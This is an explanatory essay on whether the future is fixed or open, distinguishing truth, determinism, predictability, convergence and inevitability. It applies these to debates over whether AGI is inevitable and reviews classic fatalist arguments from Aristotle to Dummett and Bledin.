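# Is the Future Fixed or Open? Fatalism, Determinism and Human Choice About Advanced Technology

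## What it means to call the future fixed or open

Fatalism is the old doctrine that no one has the power to do anything other than what they actually do. Causal determinism, also an old doctrine, is the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. A more recent dispute is about whether inventions arrive in an order of their own or people decide how technology develops. These ideas now come up in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can, and about frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

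*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that the course of civilization "has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives, and that attempts to steer it "will only delay the inevitable". The three are the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants AI agents to take over entire jobs, and they published the essay in October 2025. Three months earlier, the journalist Garrison Lovely had argued the reverse in *The Guardian* and in his newsletter, Obsolete: "No technology is inevitable, not even something as tempting as AGI". He argued that technology comes out of human choices, and that people can shape the forces behind those choices.

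How far the two sides contradict each other depends on what they mean by "fixed", which has at least five meanings. Someone who calls an outcome fixed may mean that there is already a truth about whether it will happen, that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, that people can predict the outcome, that many different routes lead to it, or that some person or group cannot prevent it. "Open" also has at least five meanings, each denying one of these. The meanings are hard to keep apart. Hodroj, Latham and Miller (2023), in *Our Naïve Representation of Time and of the Open Future*, asked people online whether the actual world is more like one whose laws leave several futures possible or one whose laws leave only one. They excluded 579 of the 856 participants for failing comprehension questions about the worlds and theories of time described to them, though some may have failed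 because they were rushing through to collect the two-dollar payment.

The sentence "AGI will be built by 2040", meaning by the end of that year, can serve as an example, but nobody can test it without a definition of AGI. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote this definition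 in *The Myth of AGI*, where they attack the term "AGI" as hopelessly vague. If AGI is defined loosely enough, the 2040 sentence has already come true and describes a past that nobody can change. The example is useful only with a demanding definition, such as a system able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do.

| Meaning of "fixed" | Claim about "AGI will be built by 2040" | What would make the claim true | What would refute it |
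|---|---|---|---|
| Already true | The sentence is true today | Someone does build AGI by then, and statements about the future can be true in advance | 2040 ends without AGI, or such statements have no truth value until the event |
| Determined | The present state of the world and the laws of nature rule out any other result | AGI by 2040 follows strictly from that state and those laws | One future that fits the same state and laws and lacks AGI in 2040 |
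| Predictable | People can foresee it reliably | A method with a good record on comparable questions gives a near-certain and correct yes | No method available to people does better than rough odds |
| Convergent | Most routes that history could take from here lead to it | The result survives changes of founders, companies, elections and discoveries | A small change that would push AGI past 2040 |
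| Inevitable for an agent | A named agent cannot prevent it | AGI arrives by 2040 whichever of its available actions the agent takes | One course of action within the agent's power that would prevent it |

If a lab builds AGI in 2037, that will confirm only that the sentence "A lab will build AGI in 2037" was true. The event could still have been undetermined, unforeseeable, a fluke and easy to prevent.

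### Truth and determination

Suppose someone writes in 2026 that a lab will build AGI in 2037, and a lab does. Most people would say the prediction was already true in 2026, even if nobody knew it then and nothing in 2026 was making it happen. Some philosophers disagree. Torre, in *The Open Future*, describes their view that statements about undecided events are neither true nor false in advance. They reject the principle of bivalence, which holds that every meaningful statement is either true or false.

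Determinism is a claim about natural law. Let S(t) be a complete description of the world at time t, and L the laws of nature. The world is deterministic if S(t) and L together logically entail S(t′) for every later time t′. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that the description must cover a great deal. For example, light from a bright star may keep someone outdoors a little longer tonight, and a month ago that light was still outside the solar system. If nothing travels faster than light, a description that fixes events on Earth one month ahead must cover a sphere one light-month in radius. A description of the world at the end of 2026 that fixes events on Earth through the end of 2040 must cover a radius of fourteen light-years. It must also include the plans, disagreements and doubts of everyone who works on AI or votes on it.

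If determinism is true, it fixes whether AGI arrives by 2040 just as firmly as it fixes next Tuesday's weather, but we can't infer either outcome from determinism alone. A single outcome can also be fixed even if determinism is false. The encyclopedia entry describes a world in which new particles appear spontaneously once in a thousand years and strict laws govern everything in between. Determinism is false in that world, but events up to 2040 could all be determined. Even if chance intervened every day, AGI could still arrive by 2040 in every future that the laws permit.

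*Fatalism* (Conee, 2005) gives an example of how a prediction can be true without being determined. According to contemporary physics, two uranium atoms can be in exactly the same condition until one decays and the other does not. Before noon, one person guesses that a particular atom will decay at noon, and another guesses that it will not. If bivalence holds, one of them is already right, even though no law or earlier state of the atom determines which.

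### Determined events that nobody can predict

In 1820 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and every position in nature. For this intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain". People have tended to treat determinism and predictability as one idea ever since.

A process can be fully determined and still be impossible to predict for long. Consider a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. The starting number determines every later one, but any error in measuring it doubles at each step. If we know the starting number to within one millionth, the margin of error after twenty steps is 2²⁰ × 0.000001, or about 1.05. That is wider than the range from 0 to 1, so the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

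Mathematicians call such systems chaotic, and the familiar illustration is a butterfly in Brazil whose wingbeat leads to a tornado in Texas a month later. *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, a paper on this butterfly effect, notes that in an otherwise identical world where the butterfly keeps still, no tornado occurs. Yet the probability of a tornado is the same whether or not the butterfly flaps, so knowing about the wingbeat would not help a forecaster predict the tornado.

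Prediction can also succeed where determinism fails. Physicists can't predict when a given uranium atom will decay, but they can predict very accurately what share of a visible lump will remain after a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that predictability and determinism have no logical connection for finite agents. A forecaster can therefore have excellent grounds for giving the 2040 sentence a probability of 95% without having shown anything about the laws of nature. Being unable to do better than even odds also doesn't show that the matter is still undecided.

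### Convergent and contingent outcomes

An outcome is convergent if many different courses of events would lead to it, so that changing the details of history would not prevent it. It is contingent if it would not have happened had some small or particular event gone differently. The difference is one of degree. In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed that the more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is.

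Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, argues that whether an event was contingent or convergent is almost completely independent of determinism. The example is the attempt on the life of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. The fact that an assassin attacked him is compatible with both his death and his survival. Even if the world is deterministic and its exact state that morning allowed only his death, we can still ask what would have followed in a slightly different world where he lived. Determinism is compatible with the world war being contingent, meaning it would not have happened in that world, or convergent, meaning the great powers would have gone to war anyway.

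Convergence doesn't need determinism either. Suppose each step in the arithmetic above halved the number instead of doubling it, and a coin toss then added 0.001 for heads or nothing for tails. Chance would enter at every step, and no one could predict the exact result. Yet after twenty steps, every possible starting number and run of tosses would end between 0 and roughly 0.002. Something similar may happen in evolution. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, surveyed genetic differences among animals, plants and yeasts. Individual mutations are unpredictable, but distinct groups have often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes.

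Biologists have argued for decades about whether the course of evolution is fixed or open, in terms that also apply to technology. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* describes the two main positions. Stephen Jay Gould held that the "tape of life", if replayed, would never give the same result. Simon Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water that follows the path of least resistance and ends up in the ocean. Barnett and colleagues use nearly the same image for technology, a stream running down into a valley. They argue for convergence, claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.

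An outcome can become more convergent over time as events rule out alternatives. For example, AGI by 2040 may have been highly contingent in 1990 and much less so in 2026. An outcome may also be convergent even if its date is not. Barnett and colleagues grant that bans and barriers can cause delay, so their thesis could be correct even if 2040 passes without AGI.

### Inevitable for whom?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett traced "inevitable" to its root, "unavoidable", and asked, "Inevitable by whom?" A person can dodge a baseball, but the universe has no interests and so avoids nothing. Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, replies that the word also has an impersonal use. If only one future is physically possible, whatever happens is bound to happen, and we can correctly call it inevitable without naming anyone. That is correct English, but "determined" already covers this impersonal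 use. It is clearer to call an outcome inevitable for an agent, whether a person, a group or humanity as a whole, when that agent cannot prevent it by anything it is able to do.

Inevitability in this sense is separate from convergence. The winning number in a lottery is highly contingent, since a slightly different bounce of one ball would change it, but it is inevitable for ticket-holders because they can do nothing to affect it. Weeds covering an untended garden path is a convergent outcome, since it happens whichever seeds the wind brings, but a gardener with a hoe can prevent it. Whether a convergence claim also implies inevitability depends on which alternative histories it covers. If they include every serious attempt at prevention, and the outcome still occurs in all of them, it is inevitable for those who would make the attempts.

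Whether the future is fixed or open can depend on the agent. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) uses a branch of logic in which a group can ensure a result if it has some joint action that brings the result about whatever everyone else does. One of the paper's models has two players and carries over easily to two labs that each decide whether to build AGI or hold back. AGI arrives by 2040 unless both hold back. Neither lab can prevent AGI alone, because the other may build it, but the two can prevent it together. If a group cannot ensure a result, no part of the group can either, but a group may be able to ensure a result that none of its parts can. The logic also doesn't settle whether the labs would ever use their joint power.

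AGI by 2040 is inevitable for humanity as a whole only if every combination of actions open to people leads to it, which is a strict standard. Barnett and colleagues make a similar claim about technology in general. They expect it to follow the same course "regardless of what choices we make now", except that choices could delay it. Lovely denies this, and the two sides would still contradict each other on this point even if they agreed about determinism or the odds of AGI by 2040.

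Fatalism, as philosophers use the word, is the view that everything that happens is inevitable for every agent. In everyday speech, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* notes, the word means resignation before an outcome thought unavoidable. A philosophical fatalist need not be resigned, and Conee observes that a fatalist can be cheerful, since things may be fated to go well. Someone who thinks AGI is coming whatever anyone does need not be a fatalist in the philosophical sense, because that belief concerns one event and leaves plenty of other choices open, such as which career to pursue or what to have for lunch. Philosophical fatalists deny that anyone has such choices, and their oldest argument starts only from the premise that statements about the future are already true or false.

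## Whether truths about the future rule out alternatives

Aristotle, in *De Interpretatione 9*, set out this argument in the fourth century BC in order to refute it. His example was a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. Today one person predicts that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and another predicts that there will not.
2. Every statement is either true or false, and these two predictions contradict each other, so one of them is true today.
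3. If it is true today that there will be a battle, nothing can now prevent one. If it is true today that there will be no battle, nothing can now bring one about.
4. So a battle tomorrow is already either unavoidable or impossible.
5. The result would be the same if nobody had made the predictions, or if people had made them ten thousand years ago, and the reasoning applies to every other event.
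6. So everything that happens was always unavoidable.

Aristotle calls such events "necessary", meaning that nothing can stop them. He found the conclusion absurd because it would leave nobody any reason to deliberate or take trouble, yet deliberation and action plainly bring things about. In his example, a cloak may in fact wear out, but until then someone could still cut it up.

Step 3 moves from "true" to "unavoidable", and some of its appeal comes from an ambiguity about what the word "necessarily" applies to. Conee separates two readings, which for the sea battle are:

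- Necessarily, if it is true that there will be a battle, there will be a battle.
- If it is true that there will be a battle, there will necessarily be a battle.

The claim is trivial if "necessarily" applies to the whole claim, but step 3 needs it to apply to the battle itself. Conee illustrates the difference with a red wall. It is necessarily true that if a wall is red, it is red, but a wall that was brown until someone painted it this morning did not have to be red.

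In symbols, let T stand for "it is true today that there will be a battle tomorrow", B for "there is a battle tomorrow", and □ for "it is now unavoidable that". The trivial claim is □(T → B), but step 3 needs T → □B. Adding T to the trivial claim gives us B, but not □B. To get □B we need □T, meaning that nobody can now prevent the prediction from being true. A fatalist who wants to avoid the fallacy has to support □T.

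According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism, the argument probably doesn't rest on the fallacy. On a more charitable reading, it assumes that a statement is true at a given time only if the state of the world at that time makes it true. Aristotle accepts that whatever is the case is unavoidable while it is the case. Someone who is bleeding may be able to avoid bleeding to death, but can't avoid bleeding now. If the truth of today's prediction consists in some present condition of the world, it is as unavoidable as the bleeding, which gives the fatalist □T.

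This version is valid, but its theory of truth has odd results for the past. The encyclopedia entry's example is the claim that a dinosaur once stood in a particular place. On this theory, the present state of the world has to make that claim true, so the claim would stop being true if the present no longer settled whether the dinosaur stood there. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz accepted that truths about the past can stop being true in this way. Most people would say that the dinosaur's having stood there is enough to make the claim true now.

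### Diodorus and the unchangeable past

A generation after Aristotle, Diodorus Cronus found different support for □T in the fact that nobody can change the past. In his "Master Argument", he argued that three claims, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, cannot all be correct: every truth about the past is necessary, nothing impossible follows from something possible, and some things are possible that neither are true nor ever will be. Diodorus accepted the first two and concluded that nothing is possible except what is or will be true, so a battle that never takes place was never possible.

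His intermediate steps are lost, but the medieval logician Richard of Lavenham recorded a similar argument around 1380. Suppose there will be a battle tomorrow. Then it was true yesterday that there would be a battle in two days. That is a truth about yesterday, so nobody can change it now. It implies that there will be a battle tomorrow, and whatever follows from something unavoidable is unavoidable too. So nobody can prevent the battle. By the same reasoning, if there will be no battle, nobody can bring one about.

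Lavenham saw four ways to respond. One can accept the conclusion, deny that whatever happens was always going to happen, deny that there either will or will not be a battle, or deny that every truth about the past is beyond anyone's control. Lavenham chose the last, which he took from William of Ockham. Modern philosophers have mostly worked out these same options in more detail.

### Taylor's naval commander

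The best-known modern argument is in Richard Taylor's *Fatalism* (1962). Taylor, an American philosopher, tried to prove fatalism from six presuppositions that he thought almost all his contemporaries shared. The first is bivalence. The fifth is that nobody can perform an act if a condition necessary for it is lacking, at the time of the act or at any other time. For example, nobody can read a page of Russian without having learned the language, or win certain elections without a nomination.

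Taylor starts with someone reading a newspaper that carries one kind of headline only if there was a naval battle yesterday, and another kind only if there was not. If there was a battle, a necessary condition for reading the no-battle headline is missing, so the reader does not have the power to read it. If there was no battle, the same is true of the battle headline. Either there was a battle or there wasn't, so there is one headline the reader lacks the power to read. Nobody objects to this, because we all think we have no control over what happened yesterday.

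Then he considers a naval commander who is about to issue the order of the day. Given everything else about the situation, one order would ensure a battle tomorrow and another would ensure that there is none. If an order ensures a battle, it can't occur without the battle, so the battle is a necessary condition of the order. In the same way, the absence of a battle is a necessary condition of the peaceful order. If there will be a battle tomorrow, that condition isn't met, and the commander cannot issue the peaceful order. If there will be no battle, the commander cannot issue the order to fight. Either there will be a battle or there won't, so one of the two orders is not within the commander's power.

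Taylor argued that tomorrow's battle can limit what people can do today, even though it comes later. He made no claim about causes, which may well work only forwards, but necessary and sufficient conditions can hold between events in either order. He thought the only way to avoid fatalism was to give up bivalence. Apart from our feelings of control, he saw no good philosophical reasons against fatalism and "very strong ones in its favor".

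The problem is in the fifth presupposition. Every act is a necessary condition of itself, since nobody can stand up without standing up. Someone who stays seated therefore lacks a necessary condition for standing up and, according to the fifth presupposition, cannot do it. The presupposition thus implies fatalism even without the example of the commander and the battle. The encyclopedia's entry on fatalism suggests that people accept it because they confuse it with the more plausible claim that nobody can perform an act if it has a necessary condition that is lacking *and that the person has no power to bring about*.

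Taylor's ordinary examples still hold with the added clause. A person who opens the book without ever having learned Russian can't bring it about that they learned it years ago, and the newspaper reader can't bring about a battle yesterday. But the commander may be able to bring about a battle tomorrow by ordering one. If there will be no battle, a necessary condition for the order to fight is lacking, but the commander may have the power to supply it. To restore the proof, Taylor would have to show that the commander lacks this power, which is what he was trying to prove.

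A fatalist could complain that this begs the question by assuming that the commander has the power. But the amended principle leaves open whether anyone can do things they never do.

### Denying that predictions are true in advance

On the most common interpretation, Aristotle's solution was to reject bivalence for predictions about undecided events. Before the commander decides, "there will be a battle" is neither true nor false, and it becomes one or the other later. But "there will be a battle or there will not" seems true even tonight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, Aristotle thought it was true and Epicurus did not. Epicurus apparently reasoned that if the whole sentence were true, one of its halves would have to be true, and fatalism would follow.

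Łukasiewicz developed a logic with a third truth value, "undetermined", in the 1920s and 1930s. In his system, "p or q" is undetermined whenever both p and q are, so "there will be a battle or there will not" is undetermined when both of its parts are. Changing the details doesn't help as long as the value of the whole depends only on the values of its parts. The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that when p and not-p are both undetermined, "p or p" and "p or not-p" would then have to get the same value, although only "p or not-p" is guaranteed to be true.

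A rule based on van Fraassen's *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic* (1966) avoids this problem. Under this rule, a sentence is true now if it would be true in every way things could still turn out, false now if it would be false in every way, and otherwise neither. "There will be a battle or there will not" is therefore true tonight, although neither half is. The drawback is that the truth or falsity of an "or" sentence no longer depends only on the status of its halves, as it usually does. "There will be a battle tomorrow or there will be a football match tomorrow" also joins two undecided predictions, but it is itself undecided if it is possible that neither event will happen.

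A bigger problem concerns predictions that come true. Suppose someone said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the Grand National the following year, which he did. We would naturally say that this person was right in 1972, but if bivalence fails for such predictions, the remark was not true until the race. John MacFarlane has tried to reduce this problem by arguing that a prediction's truth also depends on when someone assesses it. On his view, the remark is neither true nor false when assessed in 1972, but when assessed after the race, it was true in 1972.

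Prior preferred to keep bivalence and say that predictions about undecided events are all false. On his account, "there will be a battle" means roughly that there is a battle in every future that is still possible. Patrick Todd defends a related view in *The Open Future* (2021). He assumes that the laws of nature leave several futures possible and that future things do not yet exist, and he argues that no possible future is then the actual one. "There will be a battle" is true only if every possible future contains a battle, and is otherwise false. Carter, in *Fatalism and False Futures in De Interpretatione 9*, argues that Aristotle also held this view. In the sixth century, Boethius ridiculed people who read Aristotle that way.

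A small model makes it easier to compare the solutions. Saul Kripke, then 17, suggested in a letter to Prior in September 1958 that an undetermined future could be drawn as a tree. Logicians now call the points of such a tree moments, and each complete path through it a history. Call tonight m, and suppose that three histories pass through it:

- In h₁ the commander attacks at dawn and there is a battle.
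- In h₂ the enemy attacks at dawn and there is a battle.
- In h₃ both fleets stay in harbour all day.

The three histories are identical up to m and separate afterwards.

| Sentence uttered at m | On h₁ | On h₂ | On h₃ | Van Fraassen's rule | Prior's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There will be a battle | True | True | False | Neither | False |
| There will be no battle | False | False | True | Neither | False |
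| It is not the case that there will be a battle | False | False | True | Neither | True |
| There will be a battle or there will be no battle | True | True | True | True | False |

The model doesn't assign probabilities to the histories, so the fact that two of the three contain a battle doesn't make the probability of a battle two in three. Suppose the enemy fleet sails later in the night, and h₃ is no longer possible. Then "there will be a battle" becomes true under both rules, and by then nobody can prevent one. The fatalist's step 3, that a true prediction describes something unavoidable, therefore holds under both solutions. The argument fails at step 2, because under both solutions neither prediction is true tonight.

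Prior's rule distinguishes "there will be no battle" from "it is not the case that there will be a battle". This distinction preserves bivalence, but it is also the rule's most criticised feature, because the two sentences seem to mean the same thing in ordinary English. Todd replies that they seem equivalent because we normally assume there is one actual future, and if that future doesn't contain a battle, there will be no battle. He also points out that people often apply "not" to the wrong part of a sentence. "I don't think the film is good" usually suggests that the speaker thinks the film is not good, although someone with no opinion could truthfully say it too.

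Todd's view also raises practical problems. A bookmaker who shared it could refuse to pay out on a winning horse, on the grounds that "this horse will win" was false when the customer placed the bet. Someone who thinks that a dry day tomorrow is possible, however unlikely, should apparently give "it will rain tomorrow" a probability of zero. Todd accepts the zero and offers an account of betting that doesn't require predictions to be true. Iacona and Iaquinto (2023), in *Postsemantic Peirceanism*, think they can avoid both this problem and the one about "not". They give "will" its ordinary meaning, on which a prediction is true or false relative to each history, and apply the requirement about all possible histories only when they define truth for a whole utterance.

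These drawbacks may be worth accepting for someone who already believes that the future does not exist. Anyone who only wants to avoid fatalism can do so with fewer drawbacks by rejecting step 3.

### Predictions that later events make true

Ockham rejected Diodorus's premise that every truth about the past is now beyond anyone's control. He argued that some statements are worded as if they were about one time but are actually about a later one. For example, "It was true in 1900 that there would be a sea battle on 1 January 2100" seems to mean only that there was a year 1900 and that fleets will fight on the first day of 2100. If people alive in 2099 can prevent the battle, they can also act so that it was never true in 1900 that there would be one, without changing anything that happened in 1900.

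Philosophers now call such truths soft facts about the past. Hard facts are entirely about the past, such as the fact that Aristotle wrote about a sea battle. Another soft fact is that the builders of Stonehenge finished it before Jones mows his lawn next Saturday. If Jones doesn't mow it that day, this will never have been a fact, but Stonehenge will still have been built in the same way.

The drawback is that nobody has a satisfactory general definition of a soft fact. Defining it as a fact that logically implies something about a later time is too broad to show that all soft facts are open to influence. A statement that combines a past event with a law of nature guaranteeing some later result would count as soft, yet if nobody can change past events or natural laws, it seems as fixed as any hard fact. We don't need a general definition for truths about past predictions, though. Apart from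 a trivial connection with 1900, they concern only 2100. They are fixed only if the battle in 2100 is already fixed, so Diodorus's argument gives no independent reason to think that it is.

The distinction is much harder to apply to divine foreknowledge, the problem Ockham was trying to solve. In 1965 Nelson Pike argued roughly this. Suppose that God existed in 1900 and by nature knows everything and cannot be wrong, and that Jones mowed his lawn on 1 January 2000. Then God believed in 1900 that Jones would mow it. To have the power to refrain, Jones would have needed the power to make God's belief false, or to bring it about that God had held a different belief in 1900 or had not existed then. Pike thought all three impossible. An Ockhamist would have to say that God's belief was a soft fact about 1900, but a belief looks like a real state of a mind at that time, unlike the mere truth of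 a prediction. Boethius placed God outside time, so that there was no belief in 1900. That may not help if the past is fixed because it is real, since a timeless belief would be just as real. So foreknowledge by such a God is a more serious threat to alternatives than truth is.

A related reply to the fatalist rejects the theory of truth in the charitable reading of Aristotle. A statement's truth can depend on how things are at the time it is about, rather than at the time someone makes it. The race in 1973 made the 1972 remark about Red Rum true, just as a dinosaur millions of years ago can make a statement true today. Conee writes that the things that make predictions true are in the future, "right where they belong". Carneades, a head of Plato's Academy in the second century BC, had already made the comparison with the past. He held that a prediction can be true without any earlier causes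 that guarantee the event. He even concluded that Apollo could not have foretold that Oedipus would kill his father, because although it had always been true that Oedipus would do it, there were no earlier causes from which the god could have worked it out.

Taylor later offered another argument, in which truth alone rules out alternatives. Suppose John shaved this morning. To have had the power not to shave, he would have needed the power to make the true statement "John shaved this morning" false, and nobody has ever done that. But the power not to shave doesn't require the power to change a statement from true to false. If John had not shaved, the statement would have been false all along.

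In the branching model, this reply means that one of the three histories will actually happen, although the others are still possible. If it is h₁, "there will be a battle" is true at m, but the commander can still stay in harbour, provided that this is one of the commander's options. Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green nicknamed the actual history the "thin red line". Critics such as MacFarlane doubt that a future can be undetermined if one branch already has this special status, and ask what at m could give it that status. If tomorrow's events can give it that status, nothing at m needs to. But this answer assumes that there are facts about tomorrow, which not everyone accepts.

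### Whether the future exists

Philosophers hold three main views about which times are real. Presentists hold that only present things exist. Growing-block theorists hold that past and present things exist, and that reality grows as time passes. Eternalists hold that past, present and future things all exist. They often describe reality as a four-dimensional block universe, in which a battle in 2100 is as real as one in 1900 but located later. Presentists and growing-block theorists don't accept any future facts that could make a prediction true, so they have a reason to side with the common reading of Aristotle or with Prior. Eternalists avoid this difficulty because they hold that future events exist and can make predictions true.

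In the 1960s C. W. Rietdijk and Hilary Putnam published versions of a well-known argument for the block universe based on Einstein's special theory of relativity. According to relativity, two observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which distant events are happening now. They disagree by roughly their relative speed times the distance to the event, divided by the square of the speed of light. For nearby events the difference is far too small to notice, but it grows with distance.

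Suppose someone in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, is walking towards Earth at five kilometres an hour, and ignore all other motion. Take a moment of the walk that is happening now by Earth's reckoning. By the walker's reckoning, what is happening on Earth at that moment is what Earth's calendars place about four days ahead. If the commander's fleet fights in four days, the battle is going on "now" for the walker. The argument then goes:

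- Everything that is happening now is real, so the walker is real.
- What is happening now for one real observer is as real as what is happening now for any other.
- So the battle is real, although for people on Earth it is four days in the future.

The walker has no news of the battle, since light from Earth takes 2.5 million years to get there.

Presentists can reply that there is one true present which no experiment reveals, so at least one of the two reckonings is wrong. This is consistent with the observations, but it adds something to the world that the physics doesn't require. Another option is to stop treating the whole universe as passing through one moment at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) notes that the moments in branching-time models are a Newtonian simplification. Belnap replaced them with small local events, each with its own possible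 continuations, in a theory that combines relativity with an undetermined future. Relativity therefore counts against a single present shared by the whole universe, but it does not show that only one future is possible.

Even if the block universe theory is correct, a real future need not be an unavoidable one. Red Rum's win in 1973 is also real on the growing-block theory, and few people would conclude that no other horse could have won. Eternalists say that a battle in 2100 is likewise real without being unavoidable, and that it exists in the block along with the decisions and orders that bring it about. Gabriel Uzquiano's course notes on fatalism distinguish changing the future from affecting it. Nobody can change the future, in the sense of making something that will happen not happen. This doesn't limit anyone's power, since nobody can make something that is happening now not be happening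 now either. Affecting the future means being among the causes of what happens, and a commander who orders a battle does that even in a block universe. The ancient Idle Argument, which concludes that effort is pointless, overlooks this distinction.

Fatalists can also ask eternalists why anyone should be able to affect the future if it is as real as the past and nobody can affect the past. Presentists and growing-block theorists can answer that the past is real and the future isn't. Some eternalists, such as the philosopher Hugh Mellor, have argued instead that the direction of causation gives time its direction, so that effects come later than their causes because that is part of what "later" means. Even if no answer of this kind works, fatalism doesn't follow, because without a relevant difference between past and future, we could just as well conclude that people can in principle affect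 both.

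## Whether a fixed outcome makes effort pointless

People who think the future is fixed sometimes conclude that there is no point in trying to influence it. Aristotle thought this would follow if everything were unavoidable. Later philosophers spelled out the reasoning in the Idle Argument, which is about a sick man deciding whether to call a doctor. In Cicero's *De Fato* ("On Fate"), written in 44 BC, the argument is:

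1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero thought the argument was rightly called "idle", because anyone who followed it would never do anything. He added that the rest follows in the same way if we drop the word "fated" and say instead that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity. The argument therefore also challenges people who reject fatalism but think that predictions are true or false in advance.

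The best-known reply comes from Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC. The Stoics believed that everything is fated, so he couldn't reject step 3. Instead, he attacked the "whether or not" in the first two steps. He said that some outcomes are simple and happen whatever anyone does, while others are "co-fated" with the actions they depend on. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with a woman. In the same way, the sick man may be fated to call a doctor and to recover because of it.

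His example of a simple outcome was that Socrates will die on a certain day. This is an odd choice, since what people do often affects when they die. A safer example is that Socrates will die eventually. But the reply requires only the distinction between outcomes that depend on what people do and outcomes that don't. Knowing that an outcome is fated doesn't tell us which kind it is, so the sick man still has to find out whether doctors can cure his illness.

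Chrysippus's reply shows that effort can make a difference, but not that anyone could have acted otherwise. If the man is fated to call the doctor, he will, and the Stoics did not think he was free to do the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that seeking treatment is still in his power in a weaker sense, because fate brings the action about through him. They also thought deliberation was worthwhile. Someone who accepts a job offer after thinking it over may have been fated to accept, but it doesn't follow that they would have accepted without doing so.

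Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, and Chrysippus reportedly compared people to a dog tied to a cart. Whether the dog follows willingly or is dragged, it goes the same way. Taken literally, the comparison supports the Idle Argument, since the dog's efforts don't affect where it ends up. The encyclopedia entry suggests that Chrysippus probably meant only that nobody can successfully resist the divine plan, which already includes any attempts at resistance.

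Carneades, who had denied that truth implies fate, was not satisfied with this reply. He argued that if prior causes bring about everything, in one connected web, then everything is necessary and nothing is in our power. But some things are in our power, he said, so not everything happens by fate. Agreeing that doctors cure people does not answer this argument.

### Precautions in an air raid

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane told readers of *ARP* (1938), his book on air-raid precautions, that they could "enormously reduce" their own and their children's risk of death if they demanded the necessary protection. During the bombing of London, some people argued that precautions were pointless. The philosopher Michael Dummett describes their reasoning in *Bringing About the Past* (1964). Either a bomb is going to kill you or it isn't. If it is, precautions will be ineffective, and if it isn't,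 they will be superfluous, so there is no point in taking any. People applied this even to individual bombs, saying that one that was going to kill them had their number on it.

Rejecting bivalence doesn't get rid of this argument. As Dummett points out, someone who thinks "you will be killed" is not yet true or false can still agree that it will become one or the other. The fatalist can make the same argument from that premise.

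Dummett's own answer depends on the meaning of "if". Suppose a woman goes to the shelter and survives, while a bomb destroys her house. Logicians sometimes use a weak "if", on which a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In this sense, "if she stays at home, she will survive" is true, because she does survive. "If she stays at home, she will die" is also true, because she doesn't stay at home. The fatalist concludes from the first conditional that the shelter made no difference. That doesn't follow, because the first conditional is compatible with the second, which is part of what we mean when we say that the shelter saved her.

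On a stronger reading, the first conditional is about what would have happened if she had stayed at home. Read this way, it would show that the shelter was unnecessary, but it doesn't follow from her survival, and in this example it is false. Dummett preferred not to rely on the stronger reading because it is notoriously hard to define.

Robert Stalnaker, in *Indicative Conditionals* (1975), thought this was roughly right but that it didn't explain why the argument seems convincing. In his view, each half is reasonable under its own supposition. Someone who had accepted that they would die in the raid could reasonably conclude that precautions were pointless, and so could someone who had accepted that they would survive. The mistake is to combine these conclusions and apply them to someone who doesn't know which will happen.

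Justin Bledin, in *Fatalism and the logic of unconditionals* (2020), locates the error in the logic of "whether or not". His version of the argument, which also appears in an earlier conference paper with the same title, is about what you are better off doing. In slightly different words:

1. If you are going to die in the raid, you are better off staying where you are than taking precautions.
2. If you are not going to die in the raid, you are better off staying where you are than taking precautions.
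3. So, whether or not you are going to die, you are better off staying where you are.
4. So you are better off staying where you are.

Bledin grants the fatalist the first three steps. If we take it for granted that you will die, going outside only adds the inconvenience of interrupting your supper. The same is true if we take it for granted that you will survive. Step 3 combines these judgments. The error comes in step 4, which drops the "whether or not". What you are better off doing depends on what you know, and the judgments in steps 1 and 2 each assume something you don't know.

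Another of Bledin's examples has the same form and doesn't involve the future. Grandma Rose has two orange cats and one grey one, and Grandma Pearl has two grey cats and one orange one. One of the six cats is missing, and each is equally likely to be missing. If the missing cat is Rose's, it is probably orange, and if it is Pearl's, it is probably grey. Either way, the two colours are not equally likely. But for someone who doesn't know whose cat is missing, the colours are equally likely, because three of the six cats are orange and three are grey.

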